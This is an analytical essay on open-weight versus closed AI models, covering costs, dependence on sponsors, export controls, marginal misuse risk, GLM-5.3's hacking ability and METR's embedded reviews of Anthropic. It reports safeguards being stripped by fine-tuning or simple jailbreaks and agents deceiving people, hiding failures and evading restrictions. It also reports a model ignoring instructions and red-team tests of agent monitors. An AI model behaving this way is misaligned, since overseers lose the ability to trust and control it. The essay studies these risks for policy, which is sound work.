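Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models are catching up faster. Open models took about 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first model that reasoned step by step. They took five to six months to surpass the first reliable agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Cloutier and colleagues find that this lag has halved with each generation of models, but they have data on only three generations. For now, outsiders probably have an alternative that is three or four months behind the leading models on common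 tasks and six to eight months behind on less familiar ones.

### What it costs to use one

Open-weight models are often much cheaper than closed ones. At advertised prices, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per hacking task, against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, on tasks that both models always solved. In a similar comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the best open-weight models are not always cheaper. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot priced the model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

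These prices are for using somebody else's computers, and running a large model independently can cost far more than a small organisation can afford. The version of R1 1776 that Perplexity published uses two bytes per weight and takes up about 1.3 terabytes, so it needs at least 17 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 per chip per hour, running them all year would cost about $300,000. Compressed versions need fewer chips, and a small user can instead pay a host for each question. The user then depends on that host, but several hosts compete, so the user can switch to another that offers the same model if the first raises its prices.

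Large companies have already switched some of their work to open models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has used 25 families of Chinese models. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, which Cloutier and colleagues put at twice the volume of OpenAI's programming service at the end of March.

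Companies can't switch models as easily as hobbyists on Hugging Face can. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system. By then, the replacement it had chosen might be out of date. Open weights at least let DoorDash keep the old model running during the switch, whereas the developer of a closed model could withdraw it before customers were ready.

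### Who decides whether there is a next model

Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. A developer that earns nothing from its users needs some other reason to train and publish its next model. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, describes adoption of open models as "brutally concentrated", so many users depend on the decisions of a few sponsors.

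Users could not easily replace those sponsors. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, nearly five times as many as training the largest OLMo 3 model. At the rate that put OLMo 3's cost at $2.75 million, Kimi K2.5's final training run would cost about $13 million, not counting failed experiments. Users would also need training data, which fewer developers now describe. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with disclosed training data accounted for over 79% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025.

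Sponsors also keep some control through their licences. Meta's licence for Llama 3 bars commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, forbids using the model's answers to train other models, and requires modified versions to carry the Llama 3 name. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. When Redis changed its licence, Valkey's developers could keep improving the last open version. Users of an open-weight model could normally keep the last version under its old licence too, but without a new training run it would fall further behind newer models every month.

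Some sponsors have already returned to closed release, at least for their best models. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through Meta's own service. Muse Spark scored 155, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two months earlier, and higher than any open-weight model in Epoch AI's data. Alibaba published the weights of several Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus closed. Both companies may have had commercial reasons, since publishing a model's weights lets any host sell access to it, but the data do not show their reasons.

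Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights twelve days later. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that until then "open-weight" described only an intention, and that Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks on software before releasing it. That was probably a sensible precaution, but it shows that the sponsor also decides which abilities the forkers inherit.

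New sponsors can replace those who leave. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026, and OpenAI and Google, whose main models are closed, have released smaller open-weight ones. If five developers each had a one in three chance of ending open releases next year and decided independently, there would be a 1 in 243 chance of all five stopping. But their decisions may not be independent, particularly if they answer to the same government.

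The House Homeland Security Committee argues that leading Chinese developers are losing large sums and rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. It sees their free models as part of a plan to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. The committee has a reason to stress the danger, because it wants Congress to support American alternatives. Still, a company that loses money on free models needs somebody to keep paying for them.

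### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its export control list. The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through the developer's own service, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore find it easier to sell foreigners access to a model than to let them run it themselves.

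China's draft export controls exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and promise simpler licensing for open-source exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) explains that the outright bans cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. Both outlets are Chinese, and Global Times is state-owned.

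Leonhard Xu, a consultant at the Berlin firm Sinolytics, said that export control usually does not mean a ban, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). He added that the registration requirement would apply immediately, even to exports already under way. The government invited comments until 15 November before settling the final list.

Even a simple licence lets officials delay or refuse a particular model. Foreign users would keep the weights they had already downloaded but might not get the next ones. On Raschka's figures, if Chinese developers had published nothing comparable to Kimi K3.1 Pro or better than Ergo, the best alternative to a closed model in early December would have been about six months old instead of three. The lag would stay at about six months only as long as Amazon or another sponsor outside China kept publishing.

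### Whether openness strengthens large companies

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West make dependence on sponsors central to their argument in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). They accept that open models can make AI more transparent and let people reuse and extend it. But building a large model and offering it to millions of people takes computing power, data, skilled labour and development software, and a few large companies control much of this. Publishing a model does not give anyone else these resources.

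Widder, Whittaker and West doubt that openness alone will make the industry less concentrated, and argue that it can even strengthen the large companies. When outsiders build on a company's free model or development software, they find its faults, learn its methods and make products that work with the company's own. Meta has benefited in this way from PyTorch, and Google from TensorFlow. Users who need more computing power may then rent it from one of the same few companies. The companies can also cite openness when they ask for lighter regulation, although what they have released may leave their power intact.

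A buyer can benefit from an open model without owning a data centre. Suppose a travel company could run an open model for $400,000 a year and would lose another $150,000 because the model is a few months behind. A closed developer that charged more than $550,000 for the same work would lose the company as a customer, so the open model limits what the company pays even if it never switches. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence of this kind of competition from one marketplace, where the shares of open and closed models moved with their relative prices and abilities.

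Events since 2024 partly support this reply. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are much smaller than Google or Microsoft, have released models good enough for large companies to use. But the travel company has less bargaining power for work that only the newest closed models can do. Interconnects notes that these models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up".

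The two arguments are compatible because they mostly concern different markets. Free models can push down the price of closed ones while increasing sales of chips and cloud computing, as in the earlier example of the insurer. A regulator worried about the power of closed developers might therefore welcome open models, but one worried about that of cloud companies would need another remedy.

Bargaining power also belongs to the buyer, who may not be the person a model harms. Airbnb can use Qwen to get a better price from a closed developer. If Airbnb's assistant gives a guest bad advice, the guest cannot switch the assistant to another model. Nor do Airbnb and Alibaba have to explain what went wrong just because anyone can download Qwen.

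## Safety limits of open release

The features that let outsiders check or fork a model also leave its developer with little control over it. If Alibaba found that Qwen was giving some of Airbnb's guests dangerous advice, Alibaba could publish a better version but could not recall the old one.

| What anyone with the weights can do | How this helps outsiders check the model | What the developer loses |
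|---|---|---|
| Keep a copy indefinitely | They can repeat an old test on the same version | The power to recall a dangerous model |
| Run the model in private | They need nobody's permission to test it | The ability to notice misuse and ban the people responsible |
| Decide whether to update | They can compare old and new versions | The power to fix every copy |
| Alter the weights | They can look for the cause of a fault and correct it | Any guarantee that safeguards stay in place |

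### What a developer cannot undo

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published that August and that soon had over 3 million monthly downloads. If gpt-oss had had the same fault, OpenAI could only have published a corrected version and asked people to switch. A developer's power to change a hosted model overnight makes it harder to test, but in this case it protected users.

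Tse and colleagues point out that a fix to an open-weight model works only where the companies that built on the model choose to install it. When many products share a few base models, an unfixed flaw can cause similar failures in all of them.

Safeguards are hard to keep in place once a model is openly released. Some are filters outside the model that screen questions and answers, and anyone running their own copy can leave them out. Others come from training the model to refuse certain requests, and further training can undo that. Casper and colleagues say that enough further training can defeat the safeguards of any model, so a developer can only hope to make this harder.

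People can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless examples made models less safe. If the schools that adapted the children's chatbot trained it to explain fractions better and then repeated their safety tests, they might find that it was again giving advice on buying alcohol.

Altering the largest models takes expensive machines and skilled staff, so Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced attackers to misuse them in this way. But if even one such group publishes an altered copy, people who could never have made it themselves can use it.

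### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model's release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. It can be small even when the model itself is dangerous.

Suppose 1,000 criminals a year try to break into hospital networks, and 2% of them would succeed with older open tools. If a new open-weight model would let 5% succeed, releasing it would raise the number of break-ins from 20 to 50 a year, an increase of 30.

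| What criminals could use before the release | Break-ins without the release | Break-ins with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open model almost as good as the new one | 48 | 50 | 2 |
| Only the older open tools | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| The older open tools, and an equally good closed model that turns away nine criminals in ten | 23 | 50 | 27 |

The model in the second row is ahead of every open model, and its release adds 15 times as many break-ins as the release in the first row. In the third row, the release still adds break-ins even though a closed model can already do the same, because 900 of the criminals cannot use the closed model. Without the release, 2% of those 900 and 5% of the other 100 would succeed, which makes 23 break-ins.

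Tse and colleagues would base the precautions for releasing a model on how it compares with the best closed models, with the lightest precautions for models well behind them. This seems to be the wrong comparison for misuse, because a model could be a year behind the best closed models and still be far better than anything most criminals could otherwise get.

The table leaves out some effects. If easier hacking attracted another 200 criminals, there would be 10 more break-ins. If hospitals used the new model to find and fix their weaknesses, they might prevent 15. Real estimates are much less certain than these figures, and Tse and colleagues say most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with the alternatives.

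The calculation can also mislead when there are many releases. Suppose ten developers each publish a model that raises the criminals' success rate by half a percentage point over the one before. Each release adds five break-ins a year, so each would pass a rule that allowed up to ten more per release. Together they raise the yearly total from 20 to 70. Every release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so no developer has to justify the whole increase. Safety policies that let a company follow a rival's dangerous release have the same weakness.

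A regulator could measure every release against the tools available on a fixed date. The third developer would then fail, because its model would allow 15 more break-ins than those tools. It could fairly complain that it had added no more risk than the first developer, and blocking its release would not remove the first two models. Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing the threshold periodically in light of the cumulative trend, which is sensible, but someone would need the authority to tighten it.

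Open-weight releases can follow each other quickly. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was the open-weight model most capable of hacking. CAISI reported that Kimi K3 then overtook it, scoring 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. By the end of August, Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on Z.ai's own run of the test. The two scores come from different testers, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it does not look small.

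### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst that others could do with it. It trained versions of the model specifically for misuse in biology and hacking, and compared them with existing open and closed models. This is a stricter test than questioning the model as released, which shows only the minimum an attacker could get from it.

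Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, summarises the biology results. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting experiments, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, and published the weights.

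The results are fairly good evidence that the marginal risk was low, since people would still have had similar models without gpt-oss, but they are not evidence that the combined risk from all these models was low. The test also measured the model's answers to questions, and a person who gets good answers may still fail in a laboratory.

OpenAI was testing its own product, and nobody else had to approve its decision. It did at least try to make the model dangerous, and it published the results. But its researchers could use only the methods of 2025, and anyone who keeps the weights can try better methods later. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

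### The report on GLM-5.3

The comparison that favoured gpt-oss looks less favourable for GLM-5.3. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks on software by itself. Anthropic did not release it publicly but gave access to trusted security teams, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had strong cyber abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview. It also reported that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated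 tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Vonk (2026), who usually recommends running models on your own machine, gives the counts behind the comparison in the blog post *Open weights, no brakes*. On known flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On 100 tasks involving open-source programs, GLM-5.3 scored 4%, Mythos Preview 6% and GLM-5.2 zero. A model with a true success rate of 4% would have less than a 2% chance of failing 100 independent tasks in a row (0.96^100 ≈ 0.017), so the improvement over GLM-5.2 was probably real.

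In another test, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. This is worrying, but it is weaker evidence of what a beginner could do, because the researcher was presumably an expert and chose the target.

Anthropic sells closed models and had a commercial interest in these findings, but other testers have since supported much of what it reported. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), US government testers also called GLM-5.3 the open-weight model most capable of hacking so far, though about four months behind the leading American models. Irregular, an AI security company, reported its best result yet from an open model and said GLM-5.3 refused none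 of the attacks it was asked to carry out. Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's own figures, reported by Baptista and Chen, also show a highly capable model, but one well behind Anthropic's newest.

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | American model |
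|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete attacks on known browser flaws | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview, 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Attacks on open-source programs | 4% | Mythos Preview, 6% |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench score | 54.4% | Mythos 5, 78.0% |
| Z.ai | Attack-building tasks finished in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5, 247 |
| Irregular | Long simulated attacks completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra, 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test |

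The gap looks narrow in Anthropic's rows and wide in the others largely because Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model that was five months old. Anthropic's browser test also used ExploitBench, but its success rate is much lower, probably because Anthropic counted only complete attacks, whereas CAISI recorded progress through several stages.

In separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly copied code from memory after the testers had told it not to. This is a reason to be careful with all such scores, since a model that has memorized an answer may appear better at finding answers than it is.

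On this evidence, GLM-5.3 resembles the third row of the hospital example. It was ahead of every other open model, and most criminals could not freely use the closed models ahead of it. Its marginal risk for hacking was therefore probably much higher than gpt-oss's for biology, although none of these tests measured how many real attacks the release would cause.

Stronger safeguards would have only partly reduced that risk. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, which would deter a curious teenager but probably not a criminal gang.

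### What filtering and staged release can do

Developers have looked for protections that still work after someone downloads the model. The most promising is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Anyone who wanted the model to have that knowledge would have to teach it, which is harder than training it to stop refusing. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which filtered models resisted harmful retraining far better than models that developers had made safe after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

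Casper and colleagues report that filtering out whole fields of science has produced durable safeguards, and that several teams have greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. Filtering has worked less well on narrow scientific topics and on general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to answer harmful requests. It might therefore do little to stop the children's chatbot from giving advice on buying alcohol, which requires no specialised knowledge.

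Knowledge of hacking is difficult to filter out of training data because attackers and defenders need to understand the same flaws. A model that had learned nothing about breaking into networks would also be of little use to a hospital checking its own network for weaknesses.

OpenAI's researchers found that the filtering they tried for gpt-oss was ineffective. Another team's filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Even a good filter cannot stop somebody from giving the model a dangerous document and asking for help with it.

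Researchers have also tried to remove knowledge from finished models. Tse and colleagues say that this tends to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and that others have recovered it. A newer idea is to train the model so that dangerous abilities sit in a separate part, which the developer can leave out of the published version. In July, Dario Amodei called research of this kind by Anthropic and AE Studio promising. Tse and colleagues say the approach has so far worked only at small scale.

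Staged release controls who gets a model and when. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights last. Before that last step, Z.ai could still have fixed a fault or cancelled the release. Outside testers could also have warned the makers of vulnerable software.

A developer loses this control when it releases the weights. Z.ai had said that only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. It could enforce that on its own service, but it later published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts these temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for as long as they use the most capable hacking models.

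Tse and colleagues present the GLM-5.3 release as an example of good practice, which is unsurprising because Z.ai co-wrote their framework. Two weeks may have been enough time to run the planned tests, but it was too short for thousands of hospitals to fix the flaws the model could find.

### Attackers and defenders in computer security

Supporters of open release, including the companies that signed the July 2026 letter, argue that giving everyone a capable model helps defenders at least as much as attackers. Their argument is more plausible for hacking than for biology.

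Defenders have some advantages. A company can search its own systems for flaws before criminals do, and it can see code that outsiders cannot. If it fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the fix is safe from that attack. Open weights are also available to defenders whom closed developers overlook or turn away. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its systems after hosted American models blocked its requests.

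According to Zhang, an attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to protect against all of them. Defenders also have to be sure that an AI tool won't break the system they are protecting, whereas an attacker can just try again. Zhang cites an early survey in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers have the advantage, at least in the short term.

The safety of open release depends heavily on how long defenders have before attackers get the same tools. AISI calls the time between a closed model and an equally capable open one a window for defenders to prepare. It found that this window had shrunk from 6–10 months in most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026. It warned that it could not predict how soon an open model would match Mythos Preview, which represented a recent jump in ability. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 about six weeks later.

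Suppose that before GLM-5.3 came out, software makers had fixed 90% of the 10,000 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview. Attackers using GLM-5.3 would still have 1,000 to look for, plus any fixed ones on machines whose owners had not installed the update. A hospital that has to keep an old scanner running may not update for years.

For models that can help with hacking, the best policy may be to give defenders access first and everyone else later. Releasing a model to everyone at once would give criminals access as early as defenders, while restricting it permanently would leave small organisations dependent on a closed developer's list of trusted users. The right delay depends on how quickly people can install security fixes, and nobody seems to have measured that well enough to set one.

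### Attackers and defenders in biology

Defences against a new virus take longer to deploy than a software patch. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while even the fastest defence would take years. He cites the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines as an example of how slow even a well-funded defence can be.

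Open models could help researchers design vaccines sooner, but testing, manufacturing and delivering the vaccines would still take time. Far fewer organisations develop vaccines than have computers to protect. The developer of a closed model could probably vet most vaccine developers and give them access, so open weights may add less for defenders in biology than in computer security.

Amodei's worry is a prediction, and he says testing should settle it. An attacker would also need equipment, materials and practical skill that a model cannot supply. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' orders, which would help whether the advice came from an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

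Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. If a developer published the weights of such a model, it could not stop users from removing those safeguards.

Openness therefore seems harder to defend in biology, but filtering also works best there. A developer could publish a model that contained little information about dangerous viruses but was still useful for most other work. Some legitimate biologists would need a different model, but that is a smaller loss than leaving every hospital without help finding software flaws.

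### Closed models are not safe either

Closing a model does not prevent misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and government-linked groups already use AI tools in cyberattacks, according to AI companies' own security analyses. Tse and colleagues add that some closed developers let customers fine-tune hosted models, which can weaken the models' safeguards. Unlike the developer of an open model, a closed developer can look for misuse and cut off the users it catches.

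Closed developers can also lose control of models that nobody is misusing. AsiaOne reports that Reuters identified at least 20 studies and tests in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control on their own, as agents at American companies had. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

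Closed models can also leak. In 2023 somebody leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers. If a government is likely to steal a model anyway, publishing it adds less to that government's abilities. But a government may keep a stolen model to itself, whereas publishing the model also gives it to thousands of ordinary criminals. The risk of theft is therefore a better reason to guard closed models than to publish them.

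Casper and colleagues report that altered versions of open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. So the argument that there is little evidence of harm from open release is wrong about images. For biology and large cyberattacks, the evidence comes mostly from tests, and forecasts based on them could prove too pessimistic.

However, the lack of known attacks is only weak reassurance. Nobody can monitor private copies, so a victim may never learn which model an attacker used. The most capable models are also very new. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for little more than three months by early December 2026.

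Keeping models closed has dangers that tests of hacking and biology do not measure. Elizabeth Seger, one of Casper's co-authors, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's report on the GLM-5.3 dispute (2026). A government weighing a release would have to compare a possible rise in crime with the possibility of becoming more dependent on a few companies if the model stays closed. Marginal risk helps assess only the possible rise in crime.

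### Forks that remove caution

People who fork an open model can remove a developer's sensible safeguards as easily as they can correct its negligence. Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that DeepSeek had trained it to avoid, and many people would call that an improvement. Others have retrained models to answer requests that a developer had good reason to refuse. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

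Suppose schools publish a stricter version of a children's chatbot, and someone else publishes a version that will discuss anything. The schools have to keep theirs up to date and good enough that pupils want to use it, while the other version only has to attract people who are looking for it. Parents can choose the stricter chatbot for their own child, but a hospital has no control over which model a criminal uses against it.

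Licences offer little protection. A developer can forbid harmful uses, but Tse and colleagues note that these restrictions often disappear when people upload altered copies, and the law is unsettled on who is responsible for the harm those copies do.

A developer's safeguards are still useful, since most people will never remove them, but the developer should judge a release by what the model could do without them. Leaving an ability out is likely to last longer than training the model not to use it. Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write attacks, and depending on how it did so, that limit may last longer than a trained refusal would have.

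The same problem affects the people inside a company who are supposed to restrain it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but not once the company has published the model's weights. It also cannot stop another developer from publishing a similar model. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, and less than five months later anyone could download a model that was nearly as good at building attacks. A board that holds back a dangerous model should probably expect to gain a few months, and should decide in advance who will use that time to fix the weaknesses the model could exploit.

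## Accountability through inspection rights, law and public funding

A developer that keeps its model weights secret can still let a few outsiders examine its models and records and question its staff. They may learn things that downloaded weights wouldn't reveal, such as what the developer's unreleased models can do. The developer usually sets the terms of this access, unless a law gives outsiders a right to it.

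### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times since 2025. For the first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of its report with and without redactions. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", a small mistake that nobody could have caught without seeing the answers.

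Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

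METR saw much more for its next assessment. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a total effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI inside the company, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try unreleased models itself.

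METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Its main benchmark analysis gave a figure of 1.9, but other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR tentatively guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

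The range is wide enough to affect policy. If a legislature takes 18 months to pass a law, Anthropic's models would make about two years of progress at the old pace in that time under the lower rate, and four and a half years under the higher one. Outsiders can do little to narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether METR's conclusions depended on it.

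Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of what made its research faster would help its competitors, and the public might be less safe if they all sped up. But the same reason would justify withholding nearly anything a competitor would like to know, and the company alone decided when it applied. Such redactions would be easier to trust if an official could see the full text and restore passages removed without good cause.

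METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. By Brinsa's account, the public version of the August report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

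The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The review may have prompted this statement, or Anthropic may have already decided to make it.

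### What embedded evaluators would add

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six people received company computers and office space. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), they have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

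Inspectors with an employee's access may come across problems nobody thought to mention, because they can browse instead of having to request documents they already know exist. Even preparing for an inspection can uncover problems. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while collecting transcripts to give METR, staff found a set that their earlier search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

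Embedded evaluators can test the company's controls as well as its models. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. In October, METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses. Nobody could have run these tests on downloaded weights, because the monitoring systems are not part of the model.

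The Japanese report says that Anthropic cannot veto METR's risk analyses under the new terms, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require some redactions. The public could therefore again receive METR's verdict without much of the evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own judgement and companies find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. She also thinks it is too early to speak of "auditing" safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove.

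The danger of friendly evaluators is familiar from accounting. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for Enron. It approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it for money or operations. METR seems to meet this standard fairly well. It had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, although it acknowledges receiving access and free use of models from several developers. Accenture, a consulting firm that is another of Anthropic's evaluators, also has a partnership with Anthropic to sell Claude to businesses. It is far too large to depend on that income, but it has a reason to want Claude to sell.

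Under a voluntary arrangement, an evaluator's access depends on the company's goodwill. METR can question Anthropic's staff only as long as Anthropic agrees, and it cannot fine the company or delay a model. Anthropic and other companies have pledged to work with independent evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The pledge makes it more embarrassing for a company to turn evaluators away, but a law would be needed to prohibit it.

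### What the law requires

| Measure | What companies must disclose | To whom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | A summary of the training content | The public | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Safety tests, risk assessments and serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | The same |
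| California's SB 53 | Safety policies and reports on new models | The public | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California's SB 53 | Serious safety incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The same |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiries | Documents and testimony on request | The Commission | Usually a binding order first, then fines for breaking it |
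| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill (proposed) | The model and supporting material, before release | The Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day |

The European Union's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever the developer is based. Most of these developers must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. The Act exempts open-source models from both duties if anyone may use, modify and redistribute them and the developer has published the weights and basic facts about the design. It still requires a summary of the training data and a policy on copyright. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines deny the exemption to models whose licences limit the number of users, so Llama 3 would probably not qualify under Meta's licence.

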